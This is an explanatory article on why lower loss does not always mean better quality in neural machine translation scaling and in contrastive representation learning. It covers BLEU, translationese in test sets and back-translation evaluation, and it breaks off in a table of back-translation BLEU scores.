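# Falling loss without better quality in machine translation and contrastive representation learning

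## What the losses measure and how quality is judged

A loss function turns a model's errors into a single number, and training adjusts the model to lower that number. Researchers then compute the loss on data kept out of training, and they usually take a lower value there as the sign of a better model. Machine translation and contrastive representation learning both have exceptions. In machine translation, larger models can reach a lower loss on unseen text while the quality of their translations stalls or drops. In contrastive representation learning, a network learns from unlabelled images or text to turn each input into a list of numbers (a representation) that later tasks can use. A simpler model can have a higher loss than a more complex one and still give better representations. The two cases involve different losses, measures of quality and comparisons between models.

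### Cross-entropy and its floor

A translation model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, where "correct" means the token in a human reference translation:

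$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the reference, $y_{<t}$ stands for the reference tokens before it, $q$ is the model's probability and $T$ is the number of tokens. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of a reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.693, and the loss is their average, 0.924 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2.52, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 2.5 tokens. Perplexity increases with the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order.

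The loss depends on the model's probabilities for the reference translation. At each step of the calculation, the model receives the reference's own earlier tokens, even if it would have produced different ones, so it never writes a translation itself. A separate procedure, decoding, uses the model's probabilities to select an output. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues, 2021), the Google study behind the translation half of the puzzle, used beam search, which keeps a few partial outputs at each step (four in this study) and looks for a complete output with high probability. The quality score depends on the sentence this search returns, which is not used to compute the loss.

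No model can bring the loss to zero, because a source sentence has more than one good translation. Suppose that human translators render some word as "sofa" half the time and as "couch" the other half. The best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5 and has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, at that position. A model that gives "sofa" 0.9 and "couch" 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.204. Better training could remove the extra 0.511 but nothing else. In general,

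$$L = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of the data. The entropy $H(p)$ is the irreducible loss. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, is the reducible loss, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly. This is an identity and needs no assumption about the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the practical point that extra parameters and extra data shrink only the reducible part. More context can lower the floor itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) writes the loss as a sum over positions in a text and relies on the fact that, on average, seeing more earlier tokens never makes the next one more uncertain.

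Outside toy examples nobody knows $p$, so researchers have to estimate the floor. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models of many sizes and fitted a curve of the form $L_\infty + (x_0/x)^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is model size or compute. They interpreted the constant $L_\infty$ as the irreducible loss. For images of 8 by 8 pixels the two fits agreed closely, giving a floor of 3.12 nats per token against model size and 3.13 against compute. For mathematics problems they gave 0.28 and 0.14, and for ordinary language the largest models then available did not allow a meaningful estimate. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted a separate floor for each of their translation test sets. A published figure for reducible loss is therefore usually a measured loss minus a fitted constant, and it deserves some caution when the difference is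 small.

Quality can keep improving after loss has almost stopped falling. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their generative image models to classify photographs and found that classification kept improving with model size even after the generative loss had flattened out near its floor. They suggest that the last few bits of reducible loss may contain much of an image's meaning. In translation, by contrast, loss can keep falling without any improvement in quality.

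### Scoring a translation

The standard for translation quality is the judgement of people who read both languages. At WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, annotators in 2025 marked the errors in each output and, for 14 of the 16 language pairs, also set a slider between 0% and 100%. The guidance for the slider defined 0% as "broken", 33% as "flawed", 66% as "good" and 100% as "perfect" (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). These ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers who want to score dozens of models at many points in training need an automatic metric.

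For a long time that was BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. BLEU rests on n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, a script counts what share of the n-grams in the output also occur in the reference. The count is clipped: an n-gram earns no more matches than the number of times it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the the the" would have a perfect single-word precision against "the cat sat on the mat"; with clipping it gets 2 out of 6. The script then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$ and multiplies by a brevity penalty:

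$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ that of the reference. The penalty is there because precision on its own favours short, safe outputs. The table applies the formula to three outputs, each with "the cat sat on the mat" as the reference.

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
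|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 53.7 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |
| the cat sat on | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.607 | 60.7 |

The second output is an acceptable paraphrase, but it scores zero because none of its four-word sequences match the reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. The third is a fragment that omits the mat, yet it has the highest score of the three. Single sentences are an unfair test because in practice the script adds up the counts over a whole test set before it computes the precisions. Exact zeros are therefore rare, and many implementations handle them with smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small positive value. Even with pooled counts, though, good wording that differs from the reference still lowers the score.

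BLEU scores also depend on settings that papers often don't report. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) shows that the same English-to-Finnish output scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two. Different ways of splitting text into words moved scores by as much as 1.8 points, more than the improvement many papers report. This rules out most casual comparisons between papers. It matters much less within a curve whose points were all scored with the same program and references, as Ghorbani and colleagues' were.

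Learned translation metrics such as BLEURT and COMET use a neural network instead of word matching. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET takes the source, the output and the reference and predicts a human rating, having been trained on ratings collected at earlier WMT conferences. Learned metrics tend to agree with human judgements better than BLEU does. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU did little better than chance at matching human judgements of Spanish-to-Esperanto translations, while COMET and MetricX, another learned metric, showed significant agreement in both directions.

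### Contrastive training

Contrastive learning has no reference answers, so the training task has to come from the data. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the best-known version for images. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two randomly altered copies of each, called augmentations or views, by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of two different images form a negative pair. An encoder network turns each view into a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the representation into the vector used in the loss. Training adjusts both networks so that, given one view, its partner stands out among all the other views in the batch. After training, the projection head is discarded and the encoder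 is kept.

For a view $x$ with partner $x^+$ and $K$ negatives $x_1^-, \dots, x_K^-$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{s(x,\,x^+)}}{e^{s(x,\,x^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(x,\,x_i^-)}}$$

where $s$ is a similarity score. In SimCLR the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by a constant called the temperature. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced a loss of this form under the name InfoNCE and pointed out that it is itself a cross-entropy. As Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020), in *Contrastive Representation Learning*, put it in their review, the task amounts to classification with $K+1$ classes, one for each candidate partner. Say the true partner has a score of 2 and three negatives have a score of 0. The fraction is $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or 0.711, and the loss is 0.341. An encoder that gave all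 four candidates equal scores would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.386, which is the level of pure guessing.

Both fields train with a cross-entropy loss, but in contrastive learning the target is the identity of an image, not its content. Photographs of two different dogs therefore form a negative pair, just as photographs of a dog and a lorry do.

The loss from guessing also depends on the number of candidates. With SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images, each view has 8,190 negatives and guessing gives a loss of 9.01. With a batch of 256, it gives 6.24. Contrastive losses are therefore comparable only when the number of negatives, the temperature and the augmentations are all the same. The augmentations matter most, because they set the difficulty of the task. When Chen and colleagues used a single type of augmentation, the network could match the views almost perfectly, but the representations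 were poor. They suspect that, with cropping alone, the network could match views by colour, since most crops of a photograph share a similar range of colours. Combining cropping with colour distortion made the matching harder and the representations much better. Because the easy and hard matching are different tasks, nobody would expect their losses to rank the encoders, so this result isn't quite the puzzle of falling loss without better quality.

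In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also warn about batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's activity using averages over a batch. When each processor computes its own averages, the layer can leak information about which views belong together. The network can then match views more accurately without learning better representations. Chen and colleagues prevented this by computing the averages across all processors.

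### The linear probe

Researchers care less about how well an encoder matches views than about whether its representations are useful for other tasks. They test this with a linear probe, in which they freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations with labelled examples, and measure the classifier's accuracy on test images. With two classes, the classifier multiplies the representation by a vector of weights and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative, so high accuracy requires that a flat boundary can separate the classes. The contrastive half of the puzzle comes from *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022), which defines the quality of a representation as the error of the best such classifier.

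SimCLR became well known for its results on this test. A probe on its largest encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, matching a standard network (ResNet-50) trained directly on the labels. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still treats SimCLR as a standard method.

Chen and colleagues call probe accuracy a proxy for representation quality. Van den Oord and colleagues had earlier shown that it can be a loose one. They trained an encoder on recorded speech, then trained classifiers to identify 41 speech sounds from its representations. A linear classifier got 64.6% right. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised this to 72.5%, close to the 74.6% achieved by a network of the same architecture trained on the labels from the start. Much of the information was therefore present in a form that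 a linear classifier could not use. An encoder that scores lower than another on a linear probe may have lost information, or may only hold it in a form that is harder for a linear classifier to use.

### Three comparisons

"Lower loss goes with better quality" can be a statement about one model at successive points in its training. It can be a statement about a model family, meaning models that share an architecture and a training method and differ mainly in size. Or it can be about models from different families, such as a convolutional network and a transformer. These come apart easily. Imagine two encoders, A and B, that train on the same contrastive task:

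| | Loss early in training | Probe accuracy early | Loss at the end | Probe accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 6.0 | 40% | 5.0 | 80% |
| Encoder B | 5.5 | 35% | 4.5 | 70% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is possible. The loss is an excellent guide to quality within A or B alone, but someone who chose between them by final loss would pick the worse encoder.

The translation result is about models of different sizes within one family. Ghorbani and colleagues varied the number of layers in an otherwise fixed transformer design and trained every model for 500,000 steps on the same kind of data. Their plots of BLEU against loss show many checkpoints for each model, coloured by size, so readers can mistake one model's path over training for the effect of size. The contrastive result is mainly about different families. Saunshi and colleagues compared a ResNet (a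 convolutional network), a Vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer, all trained with the same loss and augmentations. This is not evidence that larger encoders are worse in general, and within the ResNet family Chen and colleagues found that deeper and wider encoders did better on the linear probe.

### Why this is not overfitting

Overfitting is the familiar explanation when a model's training loss keeps falling but the model gets worse in use. The model learns peculiarities of its training data, and at some point its loss on unseen data starts to rise. Researchers use held-out data to detect this.

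Ghorbani and colleagues found a case of this in the same project. They collected German documents from the web and translated them into English with a 380-million-parameter model, producing about 2.2 billion artificial sentence pairs for training English-to-German models. Training loss kept falling as the English-to-German models grew, but above roughly 400 million parameters the loss on every test set rose. They call this overfitting. With billions of examples, memorisation seems an unlikely cause, and it seems more likely that the larger models learned patterns specific to the system that produced the English. The researchers make a similar guess, that the turning point reflects that system's capacity, but they did not test it. Whatever the cause, anyone tracking the test loss would have seen it rise and known to stop.

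Overfitting, the textbook reason for a small model to beat a large one, does not explain either puzzle. A small model that does better because it overfits less should also have the lower test loss. In the translation puzzle, however, test loss keeps falling as the models grow. Stopping training earlier would not have helped, since on the affected English-to-German web text the largest models had lower BLEU than mid-sized ones throughout training. In the contrastive puzzle, the simpler encoders have the higher test loss. Saunshi and colleagues measured both the contrastive loss and the probe accuracy on unseen data, so a failure to generalize from training images to new ones cannot account for the gap between their architectures.

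## Translation models whose loss keeps falling while BLEU stalls

Ghorbani and colleagues measured how translation models improve as they grow, and the mismatch between loss and quality was one of several findings. They posted a first version of the study in September 2021, with 95 models for English and German. The version they presented in 2022 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, covers 200 models and adds models for English and Chinese. The Chinese models extend only the results on loss, and all the plots of quality against loss are for English-to-German and German-to-English.

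### The models and the test sets

A translation transformer has two stacks of layers. The encoder reads the source sentence, and the decoder writes the translation while drawing on the encoder's output. In their main experiments the researchers changed only the number of layers in each stack and kept the design of every layer the same. An encoder layer adds about 20 million parameters and a decoder layer about 25 million. They made the models larger in three ways:

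| Approach | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Parameters, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder scaling | 2 to 64 | 6 | 193 million to 1.49 billion |
| Decoder scaling | 6 | 2 to 64 | 176 million to 1.74 billion |
| Symmetric scaling | 2 to 64 | same as encoder | 92 million to 2.96 billion |

These counts leave out the 98 million parameters of the embedding and output layers, which convert between tokens and the network's internal numbers. The researchers tuned their training settings on the baseline model, which has six layers in each stack and 277 million parameters.

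The English–German training set had about 2.2 billion sentence pairs from the web, so a shortage of data should not have limited even the largest models. By the researchers' count, the 500,000 training steps took 200 days of chip time on TPUv3s (Google chips for training neural networks) for the smallest models and 2,700 for the largest, so few groups could afford to repeat the experiment.

The test sets came from web pages, news, Wikipedia and patents. Most were source-original, meaning that the researchers sampled sentences in the source language and had professional translators write the references. Most subject areas also had a target-original set, in which people wrote the reference sentences naturally and translators produced the source sentences from them. The direction matters because translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original text, which makes it easier for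 a model to predict.

### A scaling law with two sizes

Studies of language models usually fit the loss as a function of the total number of parameters. This worked badly for translation. On the English-to-German source-original web text, a single curve of that kind explained 78.8% of the variation in loss among the encoder-scaled and decoder-scaled models, because extra decoder layers lowered the loss more than extra encoder layers did. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore gave each stack its own term:

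$$\hat{L} = L_\infty + \alpha\, r_e^{-p_e}\, r_d^{-p_d}$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the predicted test loss, $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, and $r_e$ and $r_d$ are the parameter counts of the encoder and decoder as multiples of the baseline's. At the baseline size both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\alpha + L_\infty$, so $\alpha$ is the baseline's reducible loss, the most that scaling could remove. The exponents $p_e$ and $p_d$ set how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as the encoder and decoder grow. The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $p_e$, $p_d$ and $L_\infty$ separately for every test set.

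Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is 0.10, $p_e$ is 0.3 and $p_d$ is 0.5. Doubling the encoder lowers the reducible loss to 0.081, doubling the decoder lowers it to 0.071, and doubling both lowers it to 0.057. On every real test set, the fitted decoder exponent was larger than the encoder exponent.

The two-variable law explained 99.4% of the variation on the same web text, with a largest error of 0.006 nats. It also held for models not used to fit it. It explained 99.8% of the variation for the symmetric models, some of which were much larger than any used in the fit. For ten more models, whose depths the researchers picked at random, predicted and measured loss had a correlation of 0.993. Source-original test loss therefore falls smoothly and predictably with size, and these curves show no sign of trouble with the translations.

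### BLEU on the two kinds of test set

On target-original sets, BLEU rose as the loss fell. For large, well-trained models the relation followed a power law,

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = c_B\, L^{-p_B}$$

with both constants positive and fitted to the data. The exponent gives the exchange rate between the two measures: when the loss falls by 1%, BLEU rises by about $p_B$ per cent. Anyone who evaluated only on target-original text would conclude that loss is a good stand-in for quality.

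This relation did not hold on the source-original sets. Larger models still had lower test loss, but past some size their BLEU scores no longer improved. Ghorbani and colleagues write in the abstract that BLEU "stops improving after a certain threshold", which suggests a plateau, but in the section on translation quality they write that scores "begin to deteriorate". The conference version does not resolve this difference. They kept the milder wording in its abstract, but in an appendix added to that version they again describe quality as rising to a threshold and then getting worse.

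The more detailed evidence suggests that BLEU declines as models grow, at least on web text. The researchers plotted BLEU throughout training for one source-original web set in each direction. In both, the largest models scored below mid-sized ones throughout, whether the extra layers were in the encoder or the decoder. For the other source-original sets, it is safer to say that BLEU stalls. The researchers show the effect in plots but don't state how many BLEU points the largest models lose or at what parameter count the scores peak.

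The larger models might translate just as well but score lower on BLEU because their wording is further from the reference. To check this, the researchers rescored the outputs with BLEURT, which can give credit for a paraphrase. As with BLEU, scores rose as loss fell on target-original sets but stopped rising on source-original ones. This makes it less likely that BLEU's word matching explains the stall. The references themselves could still be the problem, because BLEURT uses the same ones. No people rated the translations for this study, so the evidence of lower quality comes only from automatic scores.

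### How much loss was left to remove

The larger models gained little in loss on the source-original sets. Ghorbani and colleagues estimate that scaling the baseline up 2.5 times, to roughly 690 million parameters, leaves a reducible loss below 0.05 nats on each set. Since $e^{-0.05}$ is 0.951, a perfect model could lower perplexity by at most about 5% more, and a model with four times as many parameters can achieve only part of that reduction. With the invented constants from above, the reducible loss falls from 0.048 at 2.5 times the baseline's size to 0.015 at 10.7 times, the size of the largest symmetric model. The gain is 0.033 nats, or a little over 3% in perplexity.

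The improvement in loss is small but larger than the noise from training. To measure that noise, the researchers retrained eight of the symmetric models with four random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. On source-original sets, the standard deviation of the final loss averaged between 0.0024 and 0.0057 nats, with most sets near 0.003. A gain of 0.033 nats would be about ten times the standard deviation on most sets.

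The researchers measured the spread between seeds for loss but not for BLEU, and some of their test sets have only a few hundred sentences. A single low BLEU score for one large model would therefore mean little. The main evidence for a real effect is that it repeats across several test sets, both translation directions and different ways of adding layers. The gap's persistence throughout training is weaker evidence, because successive checkpoints of one model are not independent samples.

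The small drop in loss also makes a plateau in BLEU less surprising. If loss falls from 0.930 to 0.897 and BLEU starts at 30 and follows a power law like the one for target-original text, BLEU should rise to 31.1 with an exponent of 1, or 32.2 with an exponent of 2. A plateau would miss that prediction by only one or two points, and a weaker relation near the loss floor could reasonably explain the gap. A decline in BLEU is harder to explain because it contradicts any claim that lower loss means better translations.

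### Where the layers go

Loss predicts translation quality imperfectly on target-original text too. Among models with equal test loss, those with deep encoders produced better translations than those with deep decoders. The fitted exponent $p_B$ was also consistently larger for encoder scaling than for decoder scaling, so a given percentage fall in loss came with a larger rise in BLEU.

This conflicts with the advice that follows from loss alone. Because $p_d$ is larger than $p_e$, the two-variable law predicts the lowest loss for a given total number of parameters when the decoder has more than half of them. Many developers had instead been training deep encoders with shallow decoders, because the decoder has to run once for every output token and a shallow one is faster. Ghorbani and colleagues say this practice may be suboptimal for reducing loss, but their BLEU results lend it some support.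 However, those results compare models at equal loss, not equal size. A deep-decoder model needs fewer extra parameters to reach a given loss, so the results don't establish which design translates better for a fixed parameter budget.

The power law also has exceptions. Models with a six-layer encoder and two, four or six decoder layers had higher BLEU scores than the law predicts from their loss. On some test sets, checkpoints from early in training deviated from the law too. Loss therefore predicts BLEU best for large models late in training that differ only in the depth of either the encoder or the decoder.

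### The beam-search objection

BLEU depends on the search as well as the model. The researchers chose beam-search settings for the six-layer baseline, with four beams and a fixed correction for output length, and used them for every other model because tuning them for each one would have taken too much computation. The largest models may therefore have scored lower because these settings suited them badly.

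Some of the results fit this objection. The models that do better than the power law predicts include the baseline and two similar models with even shallower decoders. Encoder-scaled models, which do better than decoder-scaled ones at equal loss, all keep the baseline's six-layer decoder, and the decoder produces the probabilities that the search uses. Ghorbani and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open whether the difference between encoder and decoder scaling comes from the search or from the architecture.

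Other results count against this explanation of the stall. The same models with the same settings kept improving on target-original text, so the settings cannot have damaged the large models in general. On source-original web text, the largest encoder-scaled models also did worse than mid-sized ones, although their decoders had no more layers than the baseline's.

Neither point is decisive. On target-original text, the larger models had much more reducible loss left to remove, so better modelling could have masked some of the damage from the search. On source-original text, there was little improvement to mask it. The study does not include a direct test, which would be to tune the search separately for a mid-sized and a large model and compare their best scores. Even if better settings closed the gap, the loss would still have failed to predict quality under the decoding procedure the researchers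 used. Beam search also has more fundamental problems than poor tuning, and these may explain more of the result.

### An exponential law from smaller models

A few weeks before the Google study appeared, another group had reported a much simpler relation. Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained models of 393,000 to 56 million parameters to translate Russian, German and Chinese into English. They varied the amount of training data as well as the size of the model, with subsets as small as 0.1% of the full data. Across these models, BLEU grew exponentially as the loss fell:

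$$\mathrm{BLEU}(L) \approx C e^{-kL}$$

If $k$ is 2, for example, a loss reduction of 0.1 nats multiplies BLEU by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, which raises a score of 20 to 24.4. Both $C$ and $k$ can differ between language pairs. In a reanalysis of older Japanese-to-English systems, a different way of splitting words into tokens changed $C$ but did not seem to change $k$. The fit was also noisy for BLEU scores below 15. Because the constants can vary, a developer can't use the curve from one language pair or vocabulary to predict the BLEU score for another.

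Gordon and colleagues offer an intuition for the exponential form. Perplexity $P$ is $e^L$, so the law can be written as $\mathrm{BLEU} \approx C(1/P)^k$. If the model sampled each word from its probabilities and wrote a translation as long as the reference, $1/P$ would be roughly the expected share of correct words, so lower perplexity should mean more matching words. They stress that this is only an intuition, because real systems use beam search and BLEU also counts longer sequences of words.

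The difference between an exponential and a power law matters less over the narrow range of losses in the Google study, where the two can be almost identical. When the loss falls from 1.1 to 0.9, BLEU rises by a factor of 1.494 under a power law with an exponent of 2, and by a factor of 1.492 under an exponential with $k = 2$.

Differences between the models explain much of the disagreement over whether BLEU always improves as loss falls. The largest model that Gordon and colleagues trained has about a fifth as many parameters as the Google baseline, and BLEU on source-original text stalls only in models well above the small end of the Google range. Gordon and colleagues' fitted law for loss has no floor, and Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that such small models were too far from the floor to reveal one. Gordon and colleagues also tested on a mix of news and film subtitles, and did not separate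 sentences by original language. BLEU could therefore keep improving with loss for small models on mixed text and still stall for large models on source-original text.

One attraction of the exponential law is that it can be used to make forecasts, but extending it to much larger models would be risky. Gordon and colleagues used it to estimate that about $60,000 of new human translations would add 10 to 15 BLEU points for Tagalog-to-English or Swahili-to-English. Those forecasts concern small datasets, where plenty of reducible loss remains. The researchers also warn that a high BLEU score on a test set does not mean translation is solved for that language pair.

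### Later studies

Four of the Google researchers also worked on *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2023). The team trained over 200 models of about 20 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on two language pairs at once, and varied each pair's share of the training examples. For each pair, the loss fell as a power law in model size toward a floor. Changing the shares changed the multiplier in that law but left the exponent and the floor about the same.

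They then decoded translations with beam search and found an almost linear relation between quality and loss for English-to-German. This held on held-out web text for ChrF, a score like BLEU that matches character sequences instead of words, and on news for BLEURT. They report no plateau or decline in quality.

This is evidence that loss and quality can improve together over a wide range of sizes, but it is a weak test of the earlier result. Fernandes and colleagues did not compare source-original with target-original text, and their models were effectively smaller than their parameter counts suggest. They found that, for translation out of English, a model that spends a share $p$ of its training on one language pair performs about as well on that pair as a single-pair model with $p$ times the parameters. With an even split, their largest model, at a billion parameters, therefore corresponds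 to a German model of about 500 million. That is below the 690 million or so at which reducible loss on the earlier source-original sets had shrunk to under 0.05. Only the models trained mainly on German reach larger effective sizes.

Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, went up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their six models have no separate encoder, and a single stack reads the source and then writes the translation. They trained them on general and financial texts in eight European languages and found that lower loss went with better scores on general text. On financial text the metrics disagreed:

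| Parameters | General: BLEU | General: COMET | Financial: BLEU | Financial: COMET | Financial: CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 29.62 | 81.31 | 44.63 | 86.95 | 80.88 |
| 160 million | 32.43 | 84.00 | 49.02 | 88.27 | 81.80 |
| 410 million | 33.60 | 84.81 | 50.85 | 88.64 | 81.73 |
| 610 million | 34.08 | 85.10 | 52.00 | 88.85 | 81.71 |
| 1 billion | 34.42 | 85.10 | 53.28 | 89.98 | 81.61 |
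| 6.9 billion | 36.07 | 85.88 | 58.34 | 89.62 | 81.35 |

CometKiwi is a learned metric that looks at the source and the output but not at a reference. Its average on financial text peaks at 160 million parameters and then slips by about half a point, while BLEU gains more than nine. (The researchers place the peak at 610 million, which does not match their averages. They also write that COMET always rises with size, which would be true of the financial column if 89.98 were a misprint for 88.98.)

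Caillaut and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that CometKiwi scores financial translations inaccurately because its training data are mostly general text. BLEU may also overstate the gain, since some financial documents follow a fixed template and a model can score well by learning the standard phrases. Either way, this pattern differs from the Google one, where BLEU and BLEURT both stopped tracking the loss.

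The two largest models in the table also used a tenth of the other models' learning rate, because training had been unstable, so they differ from the smaller ones in more than size. Caillaut and colleagues fitted a curve of loss against size to the five smaller models, but unlike the Google law, it predicted loss poorly for the largest. They did not separate their test sentences by original language.

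More recent work adds little. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) includes 63 English-to-German training runs that vary the amount and quality of the data, but it measures success by loss on held-out text, so it can't reveal a gap between loss and translation quality. *Same-Expert Iteration Improves a Translation MoE Where Expert Communication Does Not* (2026) also compares its small English-to-German models mainly by perplexity.

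None of these later studies repeats the comparison between source-original and target-original text with models as large as Google's, so the evidence for a decline still comes from one project. Ghorbani and colleagues released all their models' translations, so other researchers could check this evidence without retraining the models, either by scoring the translations with newer metrics or by asking bilingual readers to rate them.

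## How translated test text affects loss and measured quality

In all the test sets where BLEU stalled, professional translators wrote the references from natural source sentences. Translated text differs from text that people write from scratch. One explanation of the stall is that translated references may be so uniform that a model of moderate size already predicts them about as well as any model could. The difference also casts doubt on the BLEU scores, because a better translation can look less like the reference.

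### What marks translated text

Translationese is the set of features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language. Martin Gellerstam introduced the term in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) describes translations as simpler, more standardised and more explicit than original text. Both human and machine translations also keep traces of the source language, which linguists call interference. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (Riley, Caswell and colleagues, 2019), a standard system translated "tax free" into French as "libre d'impôt", a literal rendering that French documents rarely use. A model trained to write more natural French produced "pas imposable", meaning "not taxable".

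The differences between translated and original text are easy to detect in long passages. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, took European Parliament speeches, some originally in English and some translated into English from five other languages, and split them into chunks of about 2,000 words. They counted only function words, such as "the" and "therefore", so that a classifier could not rely on topic. It separated translated from original chunks with 96.7% accuracy. "Therefore" was nearly twice as common in the translated speeches and "moreover" more than four times as common, while "he" was less than half as common. Translators may be spelling out links that the original left implicit and replacing some pronouns with nouns. A second classifier, also using only function words, identified which of the five languages a chunk was translated from with 92.7% accuracy,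 which shows interference from the source language.

Single sentences give much less evidence of whether text was translated. Riley and colleagues trained sentence classifiers to tell translated from original text in French and German, and these reached F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.81 and 0.85. When they matched the topics of the translated and original training examples, the scores fell to 0.68 and 0.65.

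### How soon the reducible loss runs out

Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that translated text takes less capacity to model because it is less diverse, and their fitted curves are consistent with this. A model 2.5 times the baseline's size is enough to bring the reducible loss below 0.05 nats on every source-original test set. They estimate that doing the same on every target-original set would take a model 11 times the baseline's size, or about 3 billion parameters, which is slightly more than the largest model they trained.

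Reducible loss shrinks faster with model size on source-original test sets than on target-original ones, so the scaling law has a different exponent for each. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that in earlier results for language models, by contrast, changing the test text altered only the multiplier.

This early saturation explains the small gains in loss, but it is less clear whether it explains the difference in BLEU between the two kinds of test set. The table uses the slowest test set of each kind, assumes that the encoder and decoder grow together, and uses invented values for the combined exponent $p_e + p_d$.

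| Test set | Combined exponent | Reducible loss at 2.5 times baseline | Reducible loss at 11 times | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original | 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Target-original | 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| Target-original | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.055 |

If the target-original exponent is 0.3, loss falls less on the target-original set than on the source-original set, even though BLEU kept rising only on target-original text. If the exponent is 0.5, loss falls more on the target-original set, which the explanation requires. So the two thresholds, 2.5 and 11, aren't enough by themselves to show that large models had much less to gain on source-original text.

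The sets also differ in their source sentences, which confounds comparisons between them. A target-original set has translations as its input, and these are easier to translate. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) compared the two halves of past WMT test sets and found that human ratings averaged 1.65 to 18.04 points higher (out of 100) on translated sources, depending on the language direction. BLEU did not show the same pattern, as in English-to-German, where the target-original half averaged 6.5 points higher in human ratings but was 6.3 points lower in BLEU. Because the halves contain different sentences, comparing their BLEU scores is of little use, and only the trend within each set is informative.

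Graham and colleagues recommended leaving translated sources out of future test sets, and the WMT news task adopted that practice in 2019. The advice is sensible because users mostly want translations of natural text, but it leaves researchers with source-original sets, on which loss can fall without a matching rise in BLEU.

Saturation cannot explain a decline in BLEU, whatever the right exponents are. If BLEU really falls as models grow, then either the translations get worse or they resemble the references less.

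### The same outputs against two references

Work on back-translation provides some of the clearest evidence that references can mislead. In back-translation, researchers machine-translate natural target-language text into the source language and add the resulting pairs to the training data, so the model sees much more natural text on the output side. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) compared systems trained with and without such data. For each direction, professional translators took 500 sentences written naturally in the target language, translated them into the source language, and then translated them back. Each source sentence thus had two references, one natural and one translated, and the researchers could score the same outputs against both.

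| Direction | Reference | BLEU without back-translation | BLEU with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | natural | 31.3 | 38.9 |
| English to German | translated | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| German to English | natural | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| German to English | translated | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| English to Russian | natural | 40.5 | 50.6 |
| English to Russian | translated | 49.5 | 50.4 |
| Russian to English | natural | 31.8 | 40.3 |
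| Russian to English | translated | 44.4 | 38.7 |

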